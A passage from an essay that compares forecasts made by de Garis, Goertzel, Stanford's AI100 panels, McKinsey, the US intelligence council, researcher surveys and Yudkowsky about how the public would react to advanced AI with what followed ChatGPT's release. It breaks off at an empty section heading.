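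The predicted death toll is the weakest part of the argument. De Garis took it from a graph of deaths in major wars, which rose from one million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. He concluded that the next would kill billions. Three wars are too few to establish a trend, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

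In an interview with Bayley for Vice, de Garis rejected the *Terminator* films' story of humans fighting machines. He said people would see that danger coming and "become alarmed before the machines get really smart". His scenario therefore depends on the public awakening, which starts the war, since without it there would be no Terran army and no first strike.

De Garis was also trying to bring the awakening about. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's website, he wrote that he was raising the alarm while there was still time. He described himself as a Terran in public and a Cosmist at heart, and he went on building artificial brains. His friends had accused him of hypocrisy because for about ten years he had told audiences to choose a side without choosing one himself.

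At the end of his talks, de Garis asked the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but the usual result was between 40% and 60%. He concluded that an even split would make the conflict more bitter. But the people who attended his lectures were not a representative sample of the public. In YouGov's April 2023 polls, most of the public favoured a six-month pause in AI development. His first guess may have been closer to public opinion than the votes at his talks. He seems to have partly believed this himself, since in his book he expected a majority to become Terrans once the danger was near.

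### What his colleagues objected to

Some of his colleagues said he was assuming that enough computing power would produce intelligence by itself. He did put great weight on estimates of computing power. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with some 10,000 connections each, and if every connection carries ten bits a second, the total is 10¹⁶ bits a second. A hand-held device storing one bit on each atom could process 10⁴⁰ bits a second, a trillion trillion times as many.

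De Garis accepted that knowledge was missing as well. He thought neuroscientists would gain it by exploring the brain with molecule-sized tools, which he expected by about 2020 to 2030. By 2008 he could see that computing power was not enough, because the best supercomputers ran at close to 10¹⁶ bits a second and were nowhere near intelligent. His critics had a good point, but ChatGPT did not depend on the knowledge he was waiting for. Its developers trained a network on a vast amount of text without first working out how the brain's circuits produce thought.

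Another objection came from the many colleagues who expected a "singularity", in which a machine that reached human level would redesign itself and leave people far behind almost at once. The public would then have no time to watch the gap close, hold meetings and form parties. De Garis replied that the brain was a jumble of parts that scientists would decipher one at a time over decades, so machines would improve in steps. He admitted that this was an assumption and might be wrong. Machines have improved in steps so far, though not through the brain science he expected. Chatbots have advanced through a series of public releases, and anyone could compare each one with the last.

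Goertzel disagreed with de Garis on a different point. De Garis thought the decision was binary, because nobody could ever make an artilect safe enough to satisfy a Terran. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) say he believed a vastly superhuman mind would almost certainly not care about human welfare. They contrast this with the AI writer Mark Waser's view that greater intelligence brings more cooperation. They themselves argued that developers could not guarantee a friendly AGI but could improve the odds, for example by teaching it ethics in stages. If they are right, the public can debate more than whether to build artilects, and a compromise between the two camps is easier to imagine.

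### The AGI Sputnik moment

Goertzel coined the phrase "AGI Sputnik moment" in a 2011 interview, according to *AGI Sputnik Moment*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about AI and rationality. The phrase describes a scenario in which an impressive demonstration of AGI convinces both the general public and private organisations that it is feasible. Funding then increases sharply, and AGI built through computer science overtakes rival approaches such as simulating a brain. The entry gives the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over world champion Garry Kasparov as an example of a Sputnik moment for narrow AI, which can do only one kind of task.

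Goertzel and Pitt define the moment as an achievement that makes the prospect of useful human-level AGI in the short to medium term "broadly evident to the public and policy makers". A brilliant result that only specialists understood would not qualify, nor would one that merely entertained people.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. According to University of Michigan surveys, fewer than half of American adults had heard of satellites before the launch, and about nine in ten had by the following spring. The share who could name a scientific purpose for satellites rose far less. Within a year the United States had founded NASA and passed a law to pay for more science education. Sputnik thus changed public attention and government spending, but it didn't teach most Americans much about space. Much of the alarm was about the Soviet Union, which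 had shown that its rockets were powerful enough to threaten American cities.

Goertzel's analogy leaves out the foreign enemy. According to LessWrong, he predicted only that a demonstration would show non-specialists that AGI could be built, not that there would be a government programme. Like de Garis, he was working to cause the event he predicted, and he hoped it would attract funding for OpenCog, his own AGI project.

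### Would regulation come too late?

Goertzel and Joel Pitt, a colleague at his company Novamente, argued that governments were unlikely to stop AGI either before or after a Sputnik moment.

Goertzel and Pitt thought that nobody would know what to ban before a public awakening. Useful narrow AI was already part of search engines, financial trading and military logistics, and they expected no government to order Google to return to 1997 search technology. A law against AGI alone would need a test to distinguish it from narrow AI. About a dozen AGI experts had recently held a workshop to devise such tests but had not settled on one. Goertzel and Pitt asked at what level of intelligence a regulator would forbid a conversational search tool, a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot.

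Goertzel and Pitt expected that after the demonstration, everyone would see how valuable AGI was. Some countries might ban it, but others would press ahead and gain an advantage while diplomats were still negotiating. They compared AGI with nuclear weapons, which governments have tried to control with only partial success. Other countries can detect a nuclear test because it shakes the ground, but a secret AGI project would be much harder to find. They also thought a failed ban could be worse than none, because it would drive the work out of cooperative countries and into "rogue nations" less concerned with ethics. They thought there might be time for treaties only if the demonstration turned out to be misleading and progress then stalled.

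LessWrong concludes that people should put more effort into safety research, especially open research, before the moment arrives. Goertzel and Pitt went further and recommended developing advanced AGI sooner, while there was less infrastructure for careless developers to exploit. Both were developing AGI themselves, so the advice suited their interests.

Their argument is strongest against a worldwide ban. It is much weaker against milder rules, such as compulsory testing or reporting, which a country can impose without making its companies stop. The European Union adopted such a law in 2024, after what many people would call the Sputnik moment.

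The claim about secrecy is less convincing now too. Goertzel and Pitt were thinking of a programmer quietly adding better code at a hedge fund. The most powerful models now need data centres that are full of specialised chips, use as much electricity as a town and are visible in satellite photographs. An inspector could look for these data centres, at least until someone learns to train such models with far less equipment. But Goertzel and Pitt were right about competition, as none of the leading laboratories paused after the letter of March 2023.

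De Garis reached a similar view of bans through different reasoning. He thought the public would get a ban but that determined Cosmists would evade it, perhaps in a basement or on an asteroid. Goertzel and Pitt doubted that there would be a ban.

### The predictions and the outcome

| | De Garis | Goertzel | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Talking household robots that improve with each model | One convincing demonstration of AGI | A free chat website |
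| Timing | Robots in millions of homes by about 2011, war late in the century | No date | November 2022 |
| Who reacts | Researchers, then owners, then politicians | The public, policymakers and funders | Researchers, executives, politicians and the public, within months |
| Strength | Panic, assassinations and world war | Belief in AGI and a rush of money | Widespread concern, mostly peaceful opposition and heavy investment |

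De Garis was wrong about the robot, but its body matters little to his argument. What worries the owners is that each new model converses better than the last, and a chatbot can do that without a body. He still emphasised the hardware in a later article, *The Coming Artilect War* (2012), where he predicted that by 2030 artificial brains for home robots would be one of the world's biggest industries and that millions of people, if not billions, would be willing to pay more for a robot than for a car. That date is still a few years away. ChatGPT spread faster than any household appliance could, in large part because a website needs no factory and the first version was free to use.

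His date for talking machines was more accurate than it first appears. Apple released Siri, a voice assistant for its phones, in 2011, and by the end of the decade Amazon's talking speakers were in tens of millions of homes. People joked about their limitations, as he had foreseen. They didn't become uneasy, though, and by his own argument this may be because Siri was not strikingly cleverer in 2019 than in 2011. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, had GPT-4, a more capable model, within four months.

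The years from 2023 onwards are a harder test of de Garis's argument, because chatbots improved greatly every year and gained users, as he said household machines would. If a closing IQ gap makes the public steadily more anxious, concern should have risen every year too. Instead, general concern rose in 2023 and then levelled off. Frequent users were more worried than other people that year, which fits his prediction that owners would become frightened, but by 2025 they were more optimistic than others.

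He could answer that this is the lull he described, in which people get used to the machines and stop thinking about the warnings. That is a fair answer, since he wrote about it twenty years earlier, but it makes his forecast harder to refute. If rising and flat concern both confirm it, only a lasting fall in concern would count against him. His claim that unease will increase considerably as machines approach human level could still prove wrong. The higher readings of autumn 2026 are consistent with that claim, but they followed a burst of warnings from company leaders, so they do not show that owners were reacting to the machines themselves.

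De Garis correctly predicted that researchers would voice their fears early, but he expected politicians to wait until the issue was popular. Instead, senators questioned Sam Altman within six months of ChatGPT's launch, though few voters rank AI among their main concerns even now. De Garis also expected public knowledge to lag a decade or more behind the research laboratories, but with ChatGPT the gap was less than a year.

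So far, the reaction has been much weaker than de Garis predicted. The opposition has mostly consisted of letters, lawsuits, planning objections and a few hunger strikes. No party of Terrans has gained much influence in national politics. Instead, liberals and conservatives in the United States have begun to differ in how much they fear AI, so the issue may be becoming part of an existing political division. De Garis placed the violence decades from now, so it is too early to say he was wrong about it. But he gave little weight to the possibility that people could agree AI is dangerous and still care more about the cost of living.

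Goertzel's forecast was more accurate about funding. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, less than eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch, although the companies had been partners since 2019. Investors bid up the shares of other AI companies. The funding came mainly from private companies, as his version allowed, and went to a computer-science approach rather than to brain simulation. However, that approach was large language models, not OpenCog.

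It is less clear whether ChatGPT was an AGI Sputnik moment by Goertzel and Pitt's definition. It was not AGI, and its makers were not trying to prove that AGI was near. Many Americans may already have thought it was. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, the median respondent gave a 54% chance that machines able to do almost all economically useful work better than people would exist by 2028. ChatGPT seems to have made an idea that people already half accepted feel close and worth talking about. That is nearer to what Sputnik did, since newspapers had reported plans for satellites well before October 1957.

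Goertzel gave no date and did not say whether the public would be pleased or afraid, so his forecast is less likely to be wrong than de Garis's but also less informative. Both men expected public attention to change rapidly, whereas Yudkowsky thought no event would cause such a change.

### Kurzweil's milder forecast

Ray Kurzweil shared de Garis's belief in superhuman machines but was far more optimistic about them. The two argued about it in a BBC programme, *Human V2.0*. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would routinely use intelligent assistants that understood speech, answered questions, handled purchases and often had an animated personality. Assistants that capable arrived more than ten years later than he predicted, but he was right that people would want to get information by conversation.

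He also predicted a growing "neo-Luddite" movement by 2009, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. In his account, the protesters complain that jobs require ever higher skills. They win a right to continuing education but little else, because the new technology makes most people too prosperous to join them.

The opposition Kurzweil described is closer in scale to that of 2023 than de Garis's panic is, and it is about jobs, as the Hollywood strike was. Kurzweil's explanation also has some support, since very few Americans say they have already lost work or pay to AI. But his protesters do not mention human extinction, a fear that was central to de Garis's story and that the 2023 letters put on front pages.

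## Institutional and expert forecasts, 2016 to 2021

Four documents from the period support about half of a common claim about forecasts made before ChatGPT. The claim is that mainstream forecasters, unlike de Garis or Goertzel, expected AI to spread quietly through firms and services, and so had little reason to expect mass adoption or public fear.

Two of the four documents come from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, a Stanford University project that convenes a panel of specialists every five years. A panel of 17 under the computer scientist Peter Stone wrote the first, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), about life in a typical North American city. A largely new panel of the same size, under Michael Littman, wrote the second, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021). The third is *Notes from the AI frontier* (2018), a simulation of AI's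 effect on the world economy by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey. The fourth is *Global Trends 2040* (2021), in which the US National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies, described the world that the next few presidents might face.

The Stanford panels studied daily life, so it is fair to expect them to have considered consumers. McKinsey was estimating economic output and the intelligence council was mostly concerned with rivalry between states, so their omission of chatbots is weaker evidence of poor foresight.

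### Where people would meet AI

The 2016 panel divided city life into eight areas: transport, home robots, healthcare, education, poor communities, public safety, work and entertainment. It expected people to encounter a different AI in each. The panel believed that no general-purpose AI existed and that every application took years of specialised research and "careful, unique construction". On that assumption, a program that tutors a child in algebra couldn't also draft a letter to the landlord, so there would be no single product for everyone to try.

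The panel did expect self-driving cars to stand out. They would be most people's first experience of an AI with a body, and would therefore strongly influence what the public thought of AI in general. Like de Garis with his household robots, the panel assumed that a physical machine would be what changed people's minds.

The panel came closest to foreseeing ChatGPT in its pages on entertainment, which Stanford has republished as AI100's *Imagining the Future (Annotated)* (2021). It expected people's interactions with robots and other entertainment systems to become "dialogue-based, perhaps constrained at the start, but progressively more human-like", and thought the systems would also acquire something like emotion and empathy. This describes the development of chatbots rather well. But the panel was thinking of companion robots and virtual reality in the living room, and it did not suggest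 that the same system would help with homework, recipes and job applications.

AI100's *Entertainment*, another chapter of the 2016 report, called the public's enthusiasm for AI-driven entertainment surprising and remarked that "Few predicted that people would spend hours on end interacting with a display." It recommended research into how to make such pastimes good for people, but did not consider whether forecasters might underestimate the public's enthusiasm again.

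In 2021 the second panel described AI that people already used to dictate messages, choose films and blur the background of a video call. GPT-3 had been out for over a year, and the panel knew that language models could write passages that readers often couldn't tell from human work. It wrote that "Summarization and interactive chat technologies have great potential", mainly for giving people a wider range of information than their social media feeds did. It thought GPT-3 might make conversations with these systems more natural, but warned that its text was "currently not reliable or accurate".

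A few pages later, the panel imagined AI helping someone fix a sink or cook a meal suitable for a diabetic. People now ask chatbots for this kind of help. The panel pictured a search tool that would find the right expertise and, for instance, adapt a tutorial video to the person's sink. It listed the idea among many other opportunities, including kidney exchanges, wind farms and malaria diagnosis. The 2021 panel had identified the technology and some of the uses, but it had not combined them into one product with a mass audience.

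McKinsey's simulation covers companies' use of five kinds of AI: computer vision, natural language, virtual assistants, software that automates office routines, and advanced machine learning. Under the definitions in Indue's *The Role of AI on the Global Economy*, which reprints part of the McKinsey paper, a company "adopts" AI when it tries one of the five in one part of the business, and "fully absorbs" AI when it uses all five throughout the organisation. Virtual assistants are the closest of the five to ChatGPT, but in this model companies install them. Using a chatbot at home would not count as adoption, and presumably neither would using a private account at work without the employer's knowledge.

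The intelligence council expected AI to be almost everywhere by 2040, improving medicine, transport, teaching and harvests. The closest it came to describing a consumer product was "improved software for everyday tasks". It also expected the number of devices connected to the internet to grow from about 10 billion in 2018 to possibly trillions. In its account, people live surrounded by AI they mostly did not choose, which is close to the quiet spread described in the common claim.

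### How fast it would spread

The best piece of evidence for the claim is the 2016 panel's statement that "AI does not 'deliver' a life-changing product as a bolt from the blue." The panel wrote that the technology improves continually in small steps, and that people get used to each advance and stop calling it AI.

This was a reasonable account of the research, and it remained so in 2022, since little of ChatGPT's technology was new. The mistake was to infer that products would arrive as gradually as the technology behind them. Small improvements can add up until ordinary people find a program worth using, and if somebody then puts it on a free website, the public may experience all the improvements at once.

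The panel made an exception for transport, where it thought a few key technologies had led people to adopt AI "with astonishing speed". It predicted that self-driving cars would soon be commonplace and described the change as happening "suddenly". It therefore expected self-driving cars, rather than chatbots, to arrive abruptly and very visibly.

Because driverless cars were late, the 2021 panel told readers in its notes on the first report to expect a gradual switch, as with flat-screen televisions, rather than a rapid one, as with smartphones. It cited a prediction by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist on the 2016 panel, that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 largest cities no earlier than 2028. Meanwhile, AI had been spreading through ordinary cars. Systems that warn of a vehicle in the driver's blind spot were available in 30% of new cars in 2016 and 90% in 2021. Few people are likely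 to have bought a car to try out AI, so this is a clear example of quiet spread.

The second panel was also cautious about the economy, writing that AI had not yet had large overall effects. Even in the industries and American states that used AI most, AI jobs made up only 1% to 3% of vacancies. Fourteen months before ChatGPT came out, the panel also asked its colleagues not to support hype suggesting that "the latest breakthrough is the one that changes everything".

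That advice was sensible, and the press deserved it, but self-driving cars were a poor guide to how fast language software would spread. A car has to handle rain and left turns and satisfy regulators, and its mistakes can kill people, whereas a chatbot can be wrong several times a day and still be useful. The 2016 panel had said that the particular difficulty with transport and home robots was making safe, reliable hardware. A forecaster could have concluded from this that an AI product without hardware might spread much faster.

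McKinsey's model had about 70% of companies adopting at least one form of AI by 2030, according to Netimperative, a digital marketing publication. Bughin and Seong (2018), two of the McKinsey researchers, wrote in a paper for the International Telecommunication Union that adoption might be "relatively rapid", at the high end of what earlier technologies had achieved, although several barriers could slow it. For example, late adopters might struggle to get much benefit. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI's Long-Term Impact* puts McKinsey's projected gain at about $13 trillion of extra output by 2030, or about 1.2% of world GDP a year. Compounded over 12 years, that makes the world economy about 15% larger than it would otherwise be.

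McKinsey thought the impact of AI might "build up at an accelerating pace" along an S-shaped curve, starting slowly while companies paid to learn the technology and steepening as competition forced their rivals to follow. Companies that fully absorbed AI within five to seven years might double their cash flow, while those that did not could lose about 20% of theirs.

These figures count firms and dollars, so they cannot be compared directly with ChatGPT's growth. A free chatbot could have hundreds of millions of users and barely affect either count. GDP measures what people pay for, so asking a free website about a rash or a cover letter adds almost nothing to it directly. Even a perfectly accurate version of McKinsey's model could therefore have failed to predict the events of January 2023.

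The intelligence council expected technology in general to advance faster and reach more people over the next 20 years. It did not say when any particular AI product would reach the public.

### How the public would react

Both Stanford panels expected arguments about AI, and the second described a backlash already under way, so "quietly" is the least supported word in the common claim.

The 2016 panel saw no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It thought a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon and "probably" not even possible. But it worried that if society approached AI mainly with "fear and suspicion", the resulting mistakes would slow the technology or drive it underground, and hinder work on making it safe. The panel considered pressure for more and tougher regulation "probably inevitable", and warned that misunderstandings about AI could fuel opposition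 to technologies that might benefit everyone.

The panel forecast public resistance, but its explanation has proved less accurate. It assumed that films, novels and people who didn't understand the subject would spread alarm, and that experts would have to calm the public. The pressure for regulation came, but much of it started with experts, such as the signatories of the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

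The second panel reported more about the public than the first. It said that members of the US Congress had used AI-related words more than ten times as often in their 2017–18 session as in earlier ones, and that web searches for "machine learning" had roughly doubled since 2016. It also said that press coverage of GPT-3 had stirred some public interest, the closest either panel came to recognizing that a language model could excite people outside the field.

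Its main example of opposition was the resistance of campaigners in Europe, the United States, China and Britain to the indiscriminate use of facial recognition on the public. The American movement was strongest in the summer of 2020, after the protests against police violence, when IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all announced some form of pause in supplying the technology. This backlash won more concessions from companies than the AI pause letter of March 2023 did.

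The 2016 report had asked the public to be open-minded, but the 2021 panel instead blamed developers' habit of building systems first and finding out later whether they helped. The panel wanted AI researchers to learn from climate scientists, who had been reluctant to talk to journalists and politicians but had become good at it.

The second panel thought public understanding was "starting to move beyond Terminator and robot overlord fears" towards concerns about discrimination, inequality, lost jobs, surveillance and disinformation. YouGov's later polls show that the panel was right about what bothers people most, but people added these concerns to the older fear rather than replacing it.

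The answers about extinction in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey were evidence of the older fear. The panel cited that survey, but to show that wealthy, educated and male respondents were keener on AI than others. In its chapter on dangers, the panel said that losing meaningful control of AI systems was becoming a more serious prospect as they grew more capable, but this was its own concern, not a forecast about public opinion.

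McKinsey's calculation is based on how companies and industries behave, and it allows for some economic disruption. Public feeling could affect the result only indirectly, for instance by leading to rules that made adoption slower or more expensive.

The intelligence council was the most pessimistic of the four about society. It feared that constant tracking would nearly eliminate privacy and that convincing fake media could destabilise countries. It listed "runaway AI" with engineered pandemics and nuclear war among the man-made dangers that could damage life on a global scale. The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 also grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the council presented runaway AI as a remote danger for governments to prepare for, and did not predict that large numbers of people would worry about it.

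In one of the council's five scenarios for 2040, climate change causes a worldwide food crisis, which sets off a mass movement that forces governments to cooperate. The council's analysts were evidently willing to write about sudden changes in public opinion, but they did not make AI the cause of one.

### Dating the abilities

A survey of AI researchers, also from 2016, came closer to predicting ChatGPT than any of the four documents, but it also shows how much a forecast of abilities leaves out. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues questioned 352 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Their questions included asking respondents to estimate the year by which AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems.

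After ChatGPT's launch, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the survey answers with what had happened and with the answers to Grace's repeat of the survey in the summer of 2022. These are the results for the milestones closest to what people do with a chatbot.

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 | First achieved, as Alexander graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an essay for a high-school history class | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
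| Answer easily googled factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | mid-2026 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers where no definite answer exists | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Provide phone banking as well as a human | 2022 | 2027 | not yet |

The 2016 respondents were exactly right about the history essay and at most four years off on the three kinds of question. Anyone who took these answers seriously would have expected a program to be able to do much of a teenager's homework by the early 2020s.

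None of the 32 milestones concerns whether anybody would want such a program. Two depend on public taste, a song good enough for the American Top 40 and a novel that makes the New York Times best-seller list, but both use sales as a test of quality. The only conversational service on the list is phone banking, where the machine works for a bank. According to Alexander, the survey also asked why the public doesn't understand AI. The public appears there as an audience that has failed to follow the subject, much as in Stanford's 2016 report.

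GPT-3 could already write fluent essays in 2020, but that ability did not quickly bring it a wide audience. ChatGPT followed instructions better, and it was also free, open to anyone and easy to talk to. A survey about essay writing could not have measured those last three advantages.

There are two reasons not to make too much of the researchers' accuracy. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that each participant received a random selection of the questions, so each date comes from only some of the 352 participants. Small changes of wording also produced very different answers. The median date for machines outdoing people was 2061 when the question was about every task, and 2138 when it was about every occupation.

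The repeat survey is more damaging because it closed only three months before ChatGPT came out, and ChatGPT then met five of the milestones that respondents had put four to ten years away. They even gave future dates for things AI had already done. Alexander suspects that many researchers answer such questions by feel, and say five to ten years for a moderately hard task whatever year they are asked. If he is right, the 2016 forecast for the history essay, which was seven years and so pointed to 2023, was accurate partly by luck, and some of the people best placed to foresee ChatGPT did not expect even its abilities so soon.

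### How far the claim holds

Voice assistants are the main evidence against the claim that the Stanford panels expected AI to reach people only through their employers and hospitals. Hundreds of millions of people already had an AI they could talk to, on a phone or speaker they had chosen. By 2016, Google had announced that a fifth of searches on mobile phones were made by voice (AI100, 2021, online edition of the first report). The second panel wrote of the "near ubiquity" of Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, and Littman and colleagues, summarising that panel's report, wrote that AI had made "a major leap from the lab to people's lives". China also had a sizeable chatbot market by 2021.

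But the assistants also made a calm forecast look sensible, since no wave of public fear had followed them. The Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a plan for American AI research, described personal assistants as a "wide-scale success" with short commands and questions. It also noted that they could not carry on a dialogue that built on what had gone before, as ChatGPT later could. Researchers treated this limitation as a technical problem, and the Stanford panels did not consider how the public might respond once someone solved it.

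The claim is accurate for McKinsey, which modeled adoption by companies rather than by individual users, and mostly accurate for the intelligence council. It is half true of Stanford's panels. They expected AI to arrive one area at a time and, except for cars, gradually, but they also knew that consumers liked it, and they expected opposition. None of the four forecasts included a single general-purpose program that a large share of ordinary people would choose to use within a few years, or a public that would become markedly more worried about AI within months.

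## Yudkowsky's argument that no event would raise the alarm

The institutional forecasters mostly left public alarm about AI out of their accounts. Eliezer Yudkowsky considered the possibility, but thought no advance, however dramatic, would ever win over the public and the experts. The question mattered to his own plans because in 2000 he had co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI since about 2003. If such an advance was bound to come, people who were worried about AI could save their effort until then.

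### Projections from 2013 and 2014

In *After critical event W happens, they still won't believe you* (2013), Yudkowsky observes that people with unusual causes tend to expect a future event to convince everyone that they were right and to win everyone's support for the policy they favour. One of his examples was the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who hoped that greatly extending the life of an elderly mouse would make society demand a huge research programme on human ageing. Yudkowsky predicted a burst of media coverage and some worried bioethicists, then silence after a week.

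His other example was AI. He predicted that the public would see no difference between the latest breakthrough and earlier ones, such as Deep Blue's chess victory or IBM's Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. People who talked about robot overlords would keep talking about them. Others would use fears about jobs to argue for things they already wanted, such as a basic income. The "same tiny segment" of people would go on worrying about superhuman AI. He thought that if more scientists came to expect it, they would handle the subject no better than those who already did, such as de Garis and Goertzel.

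He drew his evidence from economics. After the 2008 financial crisis the US Federal Reserve created a great deal of money, and some people loudly predicted runaway inflation. Inflation stayed below its usual trend, as most economists had expected and bond prices had indicated, but members of Congress kept questioning the Fed's chairman about it as if the prediction had not failed. Yudkowsky reasoned that AI was a much less clear subject, so politicians would learn even less from events.

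The comparison is imperfect because people can see or try a new machine, whereas low inflation is the absence of something. Several readers replied with inventions that had changed minds quickly, including the Wright brothers' aeroplane and Sputnik. Another reader pointed out that people remember those cases because they made the news, and forget the important inventions that most people ignored.

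In *Will AGI surprise the world?* (June 2014), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, quoted Yudkowsky's projection and offered a different one. He expected prestigious AI scientists to begin saying in public that AGI was plausibly two to six decades away. Officials and research funders would then start to respond, as they had to ozone-destroying chemicals in the late 1970s and to global warming in the late 1980s. He thought elite awareness of the danger from AGI was about where awareness of global warming had been in the early 1980s, but expected it to spread more slowly because AGI is harder to forecast and involves trickier philosophy.

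Muehlhauser thought leaders would see AGI coming and still fail to coordinate well enough to make it safe. He wrote "I dunno" about the general public, and guessed that people would believe "all kinds of random stuff for random reasons". His disagreement with Yudkowsky was therefore about scientists and officials, and neither man predicted that the public would become alarmed.

One of Muehlhauser's readers thought AGI might become "the next big scare", but only once people saw machines moving about and acting together, like a fleet of small drones. The reader agreed with Yudkowsky that a smarter "talking box" would strike people as a harmless curiosity.

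### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky gave the full argument in his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He aimed it mainly at AI researchers who thought it was too early to work on AGI safety. They seemed to assume that some later event would make it clear to everyone when to start. He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968.

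Gizmodo's *Watch people try to act cool in a room filling with smoke* describes an experiment in which researchers asked male students at Columbia University to fill out a survey, then left them in a room where smoke soon began pouring from a vent in the wall. The researchers recorded who went out to report it within six minutes.

| People in the room | How many reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
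| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 student in 10 |
| Three students, no actors | 3 groups in 8 |

Students on their own usually took about two minutes to report the smoke. According to Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*, the actors were told to glance at the smoke, shrug and keep writing, and to say "I dunno" if anyone asked. Nine of the ten students who sat with them stayed until the end.

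The groups of three real students are the most interesting, because nobody in them was pretending. If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did in only 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but Yudkowsky had read several replications and variations and thought the effect was plainly large.

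Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Each person is uneasy but tries to look calm while glancing at the others to see whether they are worried. The others do the same, so everyone sees calm faces and concludes that there is probably no fire.

Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm ends the stand-off by creating common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Smoke doesn't achieve this, because a student can't be sure that the others have seen it and haven't mistaken it for steam. When a siren sounds, everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too. Leaving is then the normal thing to do, so a person who leaves won't look like a coward.

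Yudkowsky noted that he couldn't remember a single fire alarm in his life that had signaled a real fire. Smoke from under a door is better evidence of fire, yet people find it easier to leave when an alarm sounds. He concluded that the fear of looking foolish keeps people from acting on the smoke, and that they mistake this fear for doubt about the fire.

He suggested that readers test this on themselves. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years may feel that this is too uncertain to act on. If they would feel quite differently about acting if everyone else on Earth gave the same odds and agreed on the right thing to do, then uncertainty about the date isn't the real reason for their hesitation.

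### Why no advance would count as a siren

An alarm for AGI would have to come well before AGI, and nearly everyone would have to agree on what it meant. Yudkowsky thought this was impossible because even experts cannot tell how close a major invention is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People often say "fifty years" just because they can't see how to do something, and they feel the same way when it is two years away. Everyone outside the leading project knows less than its members and will be even more surprised.

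These examples are hand-picked, and some AI pioneers of the 1960s made the opposite mistake, promising human-level machines within a generation. But their mistake also suggests that experts are bad at judging how far away a technology is.

Researchers also tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work is with the tools they have. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week almost anything that had been possible with neural networks five years earlier. An engineer at a leading laboratory never notices the work getting easier, because the laboratory always pays its engineers to work on whatever is still difficult.

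Yudkowsky doubted that most confident forecasts rested on any model of progress. At a conference where most members of a panel had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested a robot that could put away clean dishes without breaking them, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring between 50% and 60%. A few months later one reached about 70%, and in 2019, soon after the two years were up, others passed 90%. Yudkowsky thought that people who struggled to say what AI could not do in two years should not be sure about what it could not do in ten.

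He then considered whether an impressive achievement could settle the matter. But the first impressive things computers do tend to be easier than they looked. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people learned something about computers, but they also learned that chess doesn't require much general intelligence. Yudkowsky was more impressed by AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, because its methods were more general, though anyone could still reply that Go had turned out to be easy too.

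Yudkowsky argued that leading researchers had in effect said publicly that they would believe AGI was imminent only when they could see how to build it, when their jobs stopped feeling difficult, or when AI impressed them in ways that still felt magical. His example of the last was "the AI seeming pretty smart in interaction and conversation", which he equated with "the AI actually being an AGI already". By then it would be too late for a warning, so he concluded that "there isn't going to be a fire alarm".

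Yudkowsky also didn't expect a shock to improve matters much. Under what he called the law of continued failure, an institution that is getting something badly wrong will probably keep getting it wrong after the next disaster. His example was a country that protects bank accounts with a nine-digit number. Such a country won't become sensible when criminals steal a hundred million of the numbers, because a sensible country would already have had a better system.

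Yudkowsky did allow that opinion might shift further. Elon Musk's tweets and the support of respected scientists such as Stuart Russell had already made the subject easier to discuss. But he expected any general panic to arise by coincidence and from terrible reasoning, perhaps because of a Hollywood film, and to focus on fairly trivial dangers.

An incident from April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, gives some support to his view that people fear looking foolish. A writer alarmed by recent advances posted *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*. "EA" is effective altruism, a movement whose members fund much of the research on AI safety. The writer soon retracted the post, called it rash and apologised, but stood by the estimate of how likely AGI was. If raising the alarm was awkward among people who already worried about AGI, it was presumably more awkward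 elsewhere. But the writer also had a practical reason to retract the post, since it had no clear goal.

### Do people need a fire alarm?

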